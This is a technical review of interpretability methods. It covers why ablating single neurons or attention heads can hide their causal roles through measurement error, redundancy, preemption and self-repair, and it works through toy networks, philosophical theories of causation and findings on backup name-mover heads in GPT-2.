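Some effects are too small to measure, as Mishra found when removing single MLP neurons from the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model ran in bfloat16, a number format so coarse that the next number after 1 is about 1.008. Averaging the loss over many tokens gives a finer result, but rounding still causes errors. To estimate their size, Mishra disturbed the model by about as much as rounding would, and the loss moved by 0.0001. The median effect of removing a single neuron was about a quarter of that, 0.000024.

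Mishra also split the data into halves, ranked the neurons by their measured effects on each half, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. Mishra then did the same for groups of neurons.

| Neurons removed together | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
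| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

Larger units, such as attention heads, are easier to rank. When Huang ranked the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small on two halves of the data, the correlation between the halves was 0.974. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that removing a single parameter from larger image classifiers changed accuracy by little more than the noise, so rankings based on those changes were more reliable for small networks.

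Mishra's measurements support the claim that a typical neuron has a very small single-unit effect, if the threshold is well above 0.0001. They can't show whether an attribution method ranks typical neurons correctly. A median also doesn't rule out a few neurons with large effects. Attribution scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with measured ablation effects in a sample drawn from across the ranking. This would be very unlikely if every measurement were noise, so some neurons probably have measurable effects.

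### Cancellation or measurement error?

Mishra draws a stronger conclusion from the 50 groups of 100 neurons. Removing a whole group usually raised the loss, even though the single-neuron effects always added up to a fall, which Mishra calls cancellation and "not mere redundancy". Redundancy would indeed produce the reverse pattern, because when units back each other up, removing them together does more damage than the single-unit effects predict, as with the GPT-2 heads. Here the joint effect was about a tenth of the prediction.

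Cancellation between neurons that raise the loss and neurons that lower it does not explain the pattern either, because the sum already includes both and should match the joint effect. The sum and the joint effect can differ in sign only if removing some neurons changes the effects of others, or if the measurements are wrong.

Measurement error could be large enough to explain the size of the sums. The typical joint effect first rose above the floor of 0.0001 in groups of 100, and the sums were about ten times larger than the joint effect. If the joint effect was not far above the floor, the sums were around 0.001. A hundred independent random errors of 0.0001 would typically add up to about the same amount, because their total grows with the square root of their number. But purely random errors would make about half of the sums positive, and all 50 were negative.

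An error shared by all the measurements would explain this better. Each single-neuron effect is the loss without the neuron minus the loss of the intact model. If the measured loss of the intact model were too high by 0.00001, each effect would be too low by that amount, and the sum of a hundred effects would be too low by 0.001. The joint effect is a single measurement, so it would be too low by only 0.00001. Such an error would produce negative sums, mostly positive joint effects and a ratio of about a tenth, without any interaction between neurons. This is a conjecture, but an error of that size would be only a tenth of the measurement floor.

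Two precautions would test this. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, also found bfloat16 too coarse for single-neuron effects and repeated one experiment in float32, which keeps about seven significant digits. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a difference between internal activations shrank to between 14 and 23 per cent of its bfloat16 value when recomputed in float32. Yavuz also included an unmodified run in every batch and measured effects against it, which should remove errors common to the batch.

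With both precautions, the joint effects of Yavuz's neurons almost exactly matched the sums of their individual effects. Yavuz picked 12 neurons for each question in a 0.6-billion-parameter model and measured all 4,096 of their subsets. In three other models, which ran in bfloat16 on a different task, joint effects were about a fifth smaller than the sums. Yavuz had chosen neurons with large effects, so these results do not refute Mishra's account of ordinary neurons, but they are a reason to repeat Mishra's measurements in float32 before concluding that neurons cancel.

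### Small effects that add up

Even perfect measurements of single neurons might not reveal the damage from removing them all. Suppose that removing any one of 1,000 neurons raises the loss by 0.001, and that these effects simply add. Removing one neuron raises perplexity from 10 to 10.01. If the threshold for a near-zero effect is a loss increase of 0.01, every neuron falls well below it. But removing all of them raises the loss by 1 and perplexity to 27.2. This happens without any redundancy, since each neuron has the same effect whether or not the others are present.

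If effects add, the joint effect of k units can be as large as

k × θ,

where θ is the bound on each unit. To guarantee that removing these 1,000 neurons raises the loss by no more than 0.01, one would have to show that each has an effect of at most 0.00001. This is a tenth of Mishra's measurement floor. For large sets, it is therefore far more practical to remove the whole set and measure the joint effect directly.

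The total also depends on the signs of the effects. If each of the 1,000 neurons were equally likely to raise or lower the loss by 0.001, the total would typically be only about 0.03. Pruning by a score that selects neurons whose effects all raise the loss can therefore do much more damage than pruning randomly chosen neurons with equally small effects.

Small effects do accumulate in real models. Mishra removed random groups containing 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the neurons, and the loss rose by between 0.007 and 0.085. If the largest rise came from the largest groups, which had about 25,000 neurons, the average was 0.0000034 per neuron, about a thirtieth of the floor. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) identified the 4,587 neurons that mattered most when a model added numbers, and about 700 of them were needed to reproduce 80 per cent of the group's direct effect. The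 other roughly 3,900 supplied the remaining 20 per cent, an average of about 0.005 per cent each.

### What to report

A claim that an effect is near zero must state the threshold, the number of units removed together, the inputs, and how the effect was measured. For example, the results of Eswar and colleagues support the claim that zeroing the roughly 62,000 rows of Qwen3-8B with the lowest LRP scores raises the model's average loss on Wikipedia text by about 0.05. This joint effect is near zero if the threshold is 0.1, but not if it is 0.01.

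There is no universal threshold. Tomek and colleagues recommend justifying the choice by what depends on the result. In their example, a drug weakens a muscle, and an increase in acidity of about 0.3 pH units could explain the weakness. A change of less than 0.1 would be too small to explain it, so 0.1 is a reasonable threshold. For a relevance score, one could similarly set the threshold well below the effects of the units the method ranks as important. If the aim is to compress a model, the threshold should instead reflect how much performance loss its users would accept.

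The number of units removed matters even when the set is very small. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found four neurons in each of two small Llama models that, when removed together, raised perplexity by as much as five or six orders of magnitude. Removing any one, two or three of the four did only mild damage.

The inputs matter because averages can hide rare effects. Kramár and colleagues saw a few units that responded only to a particular name.

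The measured effect of a neuron depends on both the output measure and the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Yavuz asked a model to choose between two possible capitals of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, but replacing their values with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because the new values were nearly the same as the originals.

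## Can a neuron have a causal role if removing it changes nothing?

A neuron whose single-unit effect is exactly zero may still have helped produce the output. Philosophers have long asked the same question about ordinary events, and we can rebuild their standard examples as two-neuron networks.

### Causes without dependence

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed an influential account of causation based on counterfactual dependence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, if two separate events c and e both occurred, e depends on c when e would not have occurred without c. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and ablating a single neuron applies it to a network.

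Lewis held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. So a neuron had a causal role if ablating it changes the output, and it may have had one even if the output stays the same.

A neuron can have a causal role even if removing it changes nothing when the effect is overdetermined, meaning that several causes act at the same time and each is sufficient. In an example from *Representation in large language models* (2025), a grease fire starts in a kitchen just as lightning strikes the house, and the house burns down. Either alone would have burned it down, so the outcome doesn't depend on the grease fire or on the lightning.

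It can also happen through preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so the shattering doesn't depend on her throw, even though almost everyone would agree that she broke it.

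Lewis thought that only preemption was a fair test of a theory of causation, because people have no clear judgement about which of two simultaneous, sufficient causes produced the effect. Likewise, a relevance score of zero for Suzy's neuron is plainly wrong, but it is less obvious what score the grease fire's neuron should get.

### Two neurons under a cap

Suppose that two neurons feed an output that cannot rise above 1:

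y = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1.

The sum is 2, so y is 1. Removing only *a* or only *b* lowers the sum to 1 but leaves y at 1, so each single-unit effect is 0. Removing both neurons lowers y to 0, so their joint effect is 1.

Activation times gradient gives both neurons a score of 0, because a small change in either one leaves the sum above the cap. Integrated gradients raises both neurons together from 0. The output climbs until each neuron reaches 0.5 and then stays flat, so the output's average slope with respect to each neuron is 0.5, and so is each score. Each neuron's Shapley value is also 0.5, because it averages what the neuron adds over every possible order, and a neuron adds 1 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second.

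LRP can give either answer. If a single neuron applies the cap as its activation function, it passes its relevance of 1 back in proportion to its inputs, and *a* and *b* get 0.5 each. But one can also build the cap from ReLUs:

h = max(0, 1 − a − b), and y = 1 − h.

Here h is 0, so it receives no relevance to pass back, and both neurons score 0. Another way to build the same cap is

y = a + b − max(0, a + b − 1).

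In this version, the scores depend on how LRP treats the constant −1. If the constant keeps its share of the relevance, both neurons score 0. This matches the finding in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) that LRP reduces to activation times gradient when every activation function is piecewise linear. If the neurons divide the constant's share between them, each scores 0.5. All three versions compute the same output from *a* and *b*.

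The zeros match the effect of removing each neuron alone, and the scores of 0.5 do not. But an experimenter who trusted the zeros and pruned both neurons would destroy the output. The scores of 0.5 add up to 1, which is the effect of removing both neurons together.

Scoring both *a* and *b* at 0 can cause pruning errors when the network also contains a third neuron that is connected to nothing. All three neurons then have the same score, so an experimenter who prunes two of them at random will remove both *a* and *b* one time in three, and the output will collapse. If the method instead scores *a* and *b* at 0.5, the experimenter will prune the unconnected neuron first and then one of the pair, which preserves the output.

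*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the ReLU version with h to argue that removing inputs one at a time can underestimate their importance, as gradients can. Its method, DeepLIFT, compares each activation with a reference value and divides the resulting change in output among the inputs. With a reference of zero, it gives *a* and *b* 0.5 each. A researcher who evaluated DeepLIFT by removing single neurons would be using a procedure that the example was meant to discredit.

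*Representation in large language models* is more optimistic because researchers can rerun a language model on the same input with different parts removed, whereas nobody can go back and prevent the grease fire to see whether the house still burns. According to the paper, if the output survives each removal, it was overdetermined. But removing neurons one at a time can't show this, because two idle neurons would give the same results. Only removing both together distinguishes the cases, with a joint effect of 1 for the redundant pair and 0 for the idle pair.

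*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) proposes the standard that, on any given input, one should be able to ablate any combination of the parts labelled unimportant without changing the output. Labelling both *a* and *b* unimportant fails this standard, because ablating them together changes the output. Labelling only one of them unimportant passes, though the standard gives no reason to choose *a* over *b*. The standard is also stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once, since a pair of neurons whose effects cancel would fail it when only one of them is ablated.

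### A neuron with a silent backup

Now suppose that one neuron keeps the other quiet:

b = 1 − a, and y = a + b, with a = 1.

Here *a* is 1, which keeps *b* at 0, so all of the output (y = 1) comes from *a*. Removing *a* raises *b* to 1, so y stays at 1. Removing *b* also leaves y at 1, because *b* was already 0. Removing *a* while holding *b* at 0 reduces y to 0.

The total effect of *a* is therefore 0. Its direct effect, with *b* held at 0, is 1, and its indirect effect through *b* is −1, since *b* rises by as much as *a* falls. Activation times gradient also scores *a* at 0, because the gradient includes the response of *b*. LRP, with its usual small number in the denominator, scores *a* at 1 and *b* at 0. These scores accurately reflect what each neuron supplied, but a single-unit test would count the score of 1 as a mistake.

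Shapley values give *a* and *b* 0.5 each, although *b* was inactive. They are computed from the network's outputs after removing each possible set of neurons. Here, as in the capped network, the output is 1 unless both neurons are removed, in which case it is 0. No method that uses only these outputs can distinguish two neurons that both contribute to the output from one neuron with a backup.

Philosophers have met this limit in causal diagrams that they happen to call neuron diagrams. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (Walkingshaw and Erwig, 2011) describes a general and a major who both order a private to charge. In one diagram, either order is enough to make the private charge. In another, the general's order stops the major's from taking effect. The private responds to every combination of orders in the same way in both diagrams, but in the second only the general's order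 causes the charge, so finding the cause requires looking at the diagram's internal structure as well as its output.

### Holding the backup fixed

One natural remedy is to ask whether the outcome would depend on the cause if the backup were out of the way. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) builds its definition of causation on this idea, and an earlier definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl makes it precise. Such definitions concern actual causation, which is about what caused a particular event, as opposed to what generally causes what. In the version that Halpern (2015) gives in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, a set of variables X with values x is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

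1. X did have the values x, and the outcome did occur.
2. For some set W of other variables, freezing W at its actual values and changing X to other values x′ prevents the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, the second condition is just the but-for test. In the bottle example, W contains one fact, that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. The shattering does not depend on Billy's throw, whichever facts we hold fixed.

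To apply this to the networks, suppose each neuron is either 0 or 1 and the outcome is that y is at least 1. In the backup network, freezing *b* at 0 and removing *a* prevents the outcome, so *a* is a cause and *b* is not. The same experiment measures the direct effect of *a*. In the capped network, the outcome still occurs without *a* when *b* is frozen at its actual value of 1. Only the pair meets the conditions, and Halpern calls each member part of a cause. The original definition also allowed setting other variables to values they didn't have, within limits, so under that version *a* and *b* are each causes in the capped network.

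Whether *a* counts as a cause by itself in the capped network also depends on how the network is built, as LRP's scores did. In the version y = a + b − max(0, a + b − 1), the last term is a neuron with an activation of 1. Freezing it at 1 and removing *a* lowers y to 0, so *a* is a cause by itself in this version. Halpern found the same effect when he added variables for the mechanism to a story about a forest fire. He considers it a strength of the definition, because the added variables describe how the fire came about. Researchers can read a network's mechanism from its weights, but they still have to decide whether to treat neurons, heads or whole layers as the variables.

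Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the yes-or-no verdict into a number. Using the earlier definition, they count the smallest number k of other variables that one must change before the outcome depends on the cause, and define

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1).

Anything that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 win, every vote for the winner is decisive, so each voter who cast one has a responsibility of 1.

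In the capped network, *a* becomes decisive once *b* changes to 0, so k is 1 and each neuron has a responsibility of 1/2. In the backup network, freezing *b* at its current value is enough to make *a* decisive. This counts as no change, so *a* has a responsibility of 1 and *b* has 0.

| Measure | Capped: *a* | Capped: *b* | Backup: *a* | Backup: *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
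| Single-unit effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect with the other neuron frozen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Degree of responsibility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Responsibility agrees with Shapley values in the capped network only because there are two neurons. For the eleven unanimous voters, Shapley values would give each voter 1/11 of the victory, while their responsibilities of 1/6 each add up to nearly 2. Responsibility measures how close a unit is to being decisive, so the responsibilities of all units need not add up to the output.

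### What to hold fixed

Freezing lets one credit *a*, but it raises the question of which states of the network are fair to consider. In the backup network, *a* and *b* are never both 0 unless an experimenter forces them to be. Chockler and Halpern noticed the same problem with Suzy, whose responsibility of 1 relies on imagining that Billy, a perfect shot, throws and misses. If one rules that out, her responsibility falls to 1/2, because one must imagine instead that Billy does not throw. The backup network has no such alternative, so if one rules out the state in which both neurons are 0, *a* is no longer a cause. Li and Janson's concern about combinations of activations that never arose in training therefore applies to freezing too.

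*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) raises a different objection to Halpern's 2015 definition, which is that it makes one person's causal role depend, for no good reason, on an option another person never took. In the paper's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and Bob dies. If Julie could have given him nothing, changing her dose alone would have saved him, so under the definition Jane's half dose is neither a cause nor part of one. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Bob would have survived only if both women had acted differently, so Jane's half dose is part of the cause.

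For a pair of neurons, Julie's alternative corresponds to the value that replaces her neuron's activation. Suppose the output switches on when *a* + *b* reaches 1, with *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 1. If *b* can only be replaced with zero, *b* is the sole cause. If *b* can only be replaced with its average, and that average is 0.5, *a* is part of the cause too. The choice between zero and mean ablation can therefore change which neurons count as causes, as well as the size of an effect.

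Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and says the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. There is some evidence that freezing is useful in language models. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) scored two groups of heads in GPT-2 Small, one of which mainly backs up the other. The backup heads scored higher than the primary heads when each group was patched with nothing frozen (0.74 against 0.14). Averaging over sets of patched and frozen heads reversed the order, with 1.16 for the primary heads and 0.60 for the backups. At the least, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues, anyone who calls a component necessary should specify what they held fixed.

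### Mueller's argument

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability has inherited problems from the counterfactual theory of causation. Most of its causal methods change a component and measure the effect on the output, so they will systematically miss redundant causes. Mueller expects this to happen often, since a layer contains many neurons and some are likely to have similar effects.

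Mueller argues that redundancy remains a problem in graded networks because researchers usually keep only components whose effects exceed some threshold. Philosophers' bottles either break or don't, but a network's output can change slightly, so even a redundant neuron should have some effect. That effect can still fall below the threshold. For example, suppose the output of a smooth version of the capped network is an S-shaped function of 8a + 8b − 4, running from 0 to 1. With both neurons at 1, the output is almost exactly 1. Removing one lowers it by 0.018, and removing both lowers it by 0.982, about 27 times the sum of the single-neuron effects. A threshold of 0.05 would discard both neurons, even though each has a measurable effect.

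Some kinds of information may be stored redundantly more often than others. If so, the causes a search misses would not be a random sample, and the resulting picture of the network would be biased. This counts against the reply, which Mueller also considers, that missing a few causes is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable.

It is less certain how common the problem is. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several components push towards the same output, their contributions usually add, so each has its own effect. Preemption had already been documented in backup heads. Mueller says that ablation would then find the active cause and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup is partial, but in the backup network, where *b* replaces *a* completely, single ablations miss both.

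Mueller also raises the problem that dependence is not transitive. C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In a well-known example by the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

The hiker's story has the same equations as the backup network. Let *a* be 1 when no boulder falls, let *b* be 1 when the hiker ducks, and let *y* be 1 when the hiker survives. When the boulder falls, *a* is 0, which makes *b* 1, which makes *y* 1. Each link is a real dependence, but *y* is 1 whether *a* is 0 or 1. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) uses nearly the same equations to show that tracing such links backwards is not enough to find the origin of an outcome.

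Lewis wanted transitivity because it let him explain some cases of preemption. He defined a cause as anything connected to the effect by a chain of dependences. Suppose the backup network has a relay neuron *r* that copies *a*, so that y = r + b. With *a* at 1, *r* depends on *a*, and y depends on *r*, because removing *r* leaves *b* at 0. The chain correctly makes *a* a cause even though removing *a* leaves y unchanged. But the same rule also makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival, which Lewis accepted and many others find absurd. It also fails to count Suzy's throw as a cause, since at every point in her rock's flight the bottle would still have broken without it.

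Mueller expects transitivity to fail in most neural networks, unless all the information from one unit to another has to pass through a single point between them. A neuron can therefore strongly affect a later neuron that matters to the output, yet have little effect on the output. One example comes from Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. Earlier researchers had traced this ability to a circuit of features, which are patterns of activation that a second network is trained to pick out. One feature promoted the next item in a sequence, but no earlier feature in the circuit fed it, so it was unclear what activated it.

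Mueller looked for earlier features that affected this feature's activation, instead of the model's output. Some detected particular numbers, later ones detected lists of numbers, and still later ones detected increasing lists. The original circuit had left out features and connections that help explain how the model recognises a sequence. But keeping every such local cause would make a circuit unreadable, so Mueller recommends keeping only some.

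### When dependence is enough

Someone who wants to compress a network has little reason to care which neuron deserves credit. In the capped network, either neuron can be removed. In the backup network, *b* can be removed, and so can *a* as long as *b* remains to take over. The single-unit effects of zero correctly predict that each of these deletions leaves the output unchanged, while a responsibility of 1 for *a* would wrongly imply that it must be kept. Mueller accepts that, for editing or pruning, it may be enough to consider only the components that affect the output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Northcott (2021) for a stronger view, that preemption does not undermine the identification of causation with dependence.

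For this purpose, the output must be tested for dependence on the whole set of neurons to be deleted, and the output of both networks depends on *a* and *b* together.

Two neurons may also be redundant on some inputs but not on others. Mueller imagines a neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help a model predict country names. If a text is full of both kinds of terms, either neuron might be enough, and removing the geography neuron would change nothing. But in a passage about rivers and mountains, the politics neuron would be inactive, so removing the geography neuron could make the model fail to predict the country's name.

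## What happens in trained networks when a unit with a real role is removed?

A small network that hides a neuron's effect is easy to construct by hand. Trained networks can also hide such effects, though seldom completely. The first evidence came from image classifiers, and the most detailed comes from a few attention heads in GPT-2 Small.

### Class-selective units in image classifiers

Some units in an image classifier respond mainly to one class, such as cats, which makes it natural to suppose that the network needs them to recognise that class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They measured each unit's class selectivity as

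selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂),

where m₁ is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most and m₂ is its average on all the others. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then ablated units and found that selectivity hardly predicted how much overall accuracy fell.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that removing a selective unit often barely changed overall accuracy but seriously reduced accuracy on a few classes. The pruned networks that Hooker and colleagues studied had similar damage that did not show up in average accuracy.

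Averaging can therefore explain some of the small effects without any redundancy. Later researchers also attributed small effects to redundancy. They used cumulative ablation, keeping each unit out while removing the next, so that the damage would show once no substitutes remained. But identifying which units substitute for which required a task simple enough to trace through a whole network.

### Name movers and their backups

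In indirect object identification, the model has to supply the name that has appeared only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this ability in GPT-2 Small to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that one name has appeared twice. The S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name, and the name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

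Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting the logit of the repeated name from the logit of the right one. This margin averaged 3.56 and was positive 99.3 per cent of the time. To find heads that affect the margin directly, they replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names, but only along the direct path to the logits. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (numbered by layer, then head) strongly raised the margin, while 10.7 and 11.10 strongly lowered it. They called the last two negative name movers, because these heads lower the logit of whatever name they attend to.

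They replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages to check that they had not missed any copies. The margin fell by only 5 per cent. When they repeated the search in the damaged model, they found other heads supplying the name and called the eight strongest backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the repeated name.

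*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured both groups on a single sentence pattern, ablating with zeros instead of averages. The intact network's margin on that pattern was 2.57, and the table shows how much it fell.

| Heads removed | Sum of single-head effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group reduces the margin by about a tenth, slightly less than the sum of its single-head effects. Testing only one group would therefore show no sign of redundancy. Removing both groups reduces the margin by half, 1.9 times the sum of the single-head effects.

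*Conditional Co-Ablation* also measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin.

| Direct contribution | Intact | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Whole margin, including other parts of the model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The model lost a contribution of 2.52, but its margin fell by only 0.28. The eight backup heads made up 1.11 of the difference, or only about half. The other 133 heads made up slightly more, 1.17, because their total contribution to the margin went from negative to positive. These include the two negative name movers, which reduce the margin less when the name movers are gone.

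The backups already contributed 0.57 before the name movers were removed. Removing one backup lowered the margin by an average of 0.046 in the intact model and 0.102 after the name movers were removed. Real backups can therefore fall between overdetermination and preemption. Their response to the removal also affected the output, since holding them at their original outputs with the name movers removed lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

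### Measuring self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and compared the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the total effect of the ablation.

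In most cases, ablating a layer had a smaller total effect on the logit than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation removes what the layer adds to the logit and may also disrupt later layers. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

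They measured the compensation by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Some of this came from attention layers contributing more, and the rest came from MLP layers lowering the top answer's logit less than before. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the MLP layers, and a linear fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance in the compensation.

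Wang and colleagues suggested that backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But the model that McGrath and colleagues studied showed self-repair despite being trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may still have encouraged it in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads, and from selected prompts to ordinary text. They defined

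self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and ablating it lowers that logit by 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In several families of models, self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete. For the same head, it varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so that removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to the effect of ablation. It is therefore unwise to correct a measured effect by assuming that self-repair always hides a fixed share of the head's contribution, such as 70 per cent.

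Rushing and Nanda are fairly unconcerned about self-repair when the goal is to find circuits. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so they would still stand out if self-repair hid a good part of their effects, and only borderline heads would be misjudged. This is less reassuring for a pruning test of low-scored units, because many of them are borderline. If self-repair reduces a unit's effect from 0.02 to 0.006 and the threshold is 0.01, the unit passes as having near-zero effect.

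### Heads that do little damage alone

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, reports a more extreme case in ten very small transformers, each with 16 attention heads and four MLP layers. They learned to sort lists of three to seven numbers, and Ye tested them on longer lists. Ye scored each component by how steeply the loss changed with its weights, a cruder measure than activation times gradient, and compared the scores with the accuracy lost when the component was removed. The rank correlation averaged only 0.27, compared with 0.72 on the simpler task of reversing a list.

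Ye focused on components that ranked much higher by gradient than by ablation. Removing one of them lowered sorting accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results, which overstates the effect because 14 is 43.8 divided by the average loss from a single removal. If the effects added, removing several components would lower accuracy by several times 3.1 points.

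Ye does not say how many of these heads were removed together. The ten networks had 35 of them, an average of 3.5 each, but another of Ye's experiments removed only the top two components from each network. If two heads were removed, the single ablations predict a loss of 6.2 points, and the actual loss was seven times that. If an average of 3.5 were removed, the predicted loss is about 11 points, and the actual loss was four times that. The lower ratio seems more likely, because removing the top two components caused an average loss of only 25.4 points. Even a factor of four means that single ablations badly underestimated the joint effect.

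The networks also differed a lot. In one, removing one of these components lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 14.0, less than twice as much. In another, removing them one at a time slightly improved accuracy on average, but removing them together reduced it to zero, a loss of 73 points.

The choice of output measure may explain part of this. Ye counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was right. Suppose the right number leads its nearest rival by 1, and two heads each supply 0.6 of that lead. Removing either head leaves the right number ahead, so accuracy does not change, but removing both puts it behind, and accuracy drops sharply. This happens even though the heads' contributions to the lead add and neither head compensates for the other. The GPT-2 experiments measured margins, which do not have this problem.

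Ye concludes that gradients overvalue these components, which is true when they are judged by single ablations. But the joint result suggests that the high scores reflected something real and that the single ablations were misleading. The networks also had other components that ranked much lower by gradient than by ablation. Removing the top two of these lowered performance by 13.9 points on sorting and 36.4 on reversing, so pruning by gradient could remove components that the network needs.

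### Normalisation and erasure

Self-repair does not always mean that another unit has taken over a job. Rushing and Nanda traced some of it to the final LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so LayerNorm's divisor falls from S to S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing else changes,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

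Suppose the original logit is 15, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.21, less than half of what the head supplied, because the divisor also changed by 2 per cent.

On average, this mechanism offset around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect across many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough, because they had to cap extreme values on individual tokens to get a meaningful average. The size of the effect also depends on the output measure. Rescaling multiplies the difference between two logits by the same factor as the logits themselves, so the 2 per cent change would add only about 0.05 to GPT-2's margin of 2.57.

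A second mechanism is erasure, in which a later unit subtracts part of what an earlier one adds. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. By the definition above, this counts as 0.7 of self-repair, although nothing has replaced the head.

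Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often provide much of this compensation. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, they ablated one late attention head on the tokens where it had the largest direct effects. On more than 40 per cent of these tokens, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer offset at least a tenth of the head's effect. The neurons responsible varied with the text. For a head in a smaller model, any given neuron was among the ten with the largest compensating effects on no more than 16 per cent of the tokens they examined. A neuron's average response may therefore be a poor guide to what it does on any one prompt.

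Neither mechanism accounts for backup heads that copy a name when other heads do not. To explain these heads, Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that many layers work by improving a shared draft of the answer. On this account, an early layer marks that a name needs copying, the first capable head copies it, and that head's output signals to later heads that the name has been copied. If the first head is missing, the mark remains and a later head copies the name. In support, they found that the backup name movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text, and that they start copying when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. However, some heads that perform very common operations, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to have backups.

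### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted. On their account, later units counteract a fixed proportion of an earlier unit's signal, in both the intact and the damaged model. Ablation weakens the signal, so the counteracting effect shrinks too, which looks like repair.

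In one sense the opposition must exist before the ablation, because ablation changes no weights and each later unit keeps responding by the same rule. The substantive claim is that this rule is roughly linear. A deletion gives only one point on the response curve, which isn't enough to distinguish a proportional response from a backup that switches on when the signal disappears.

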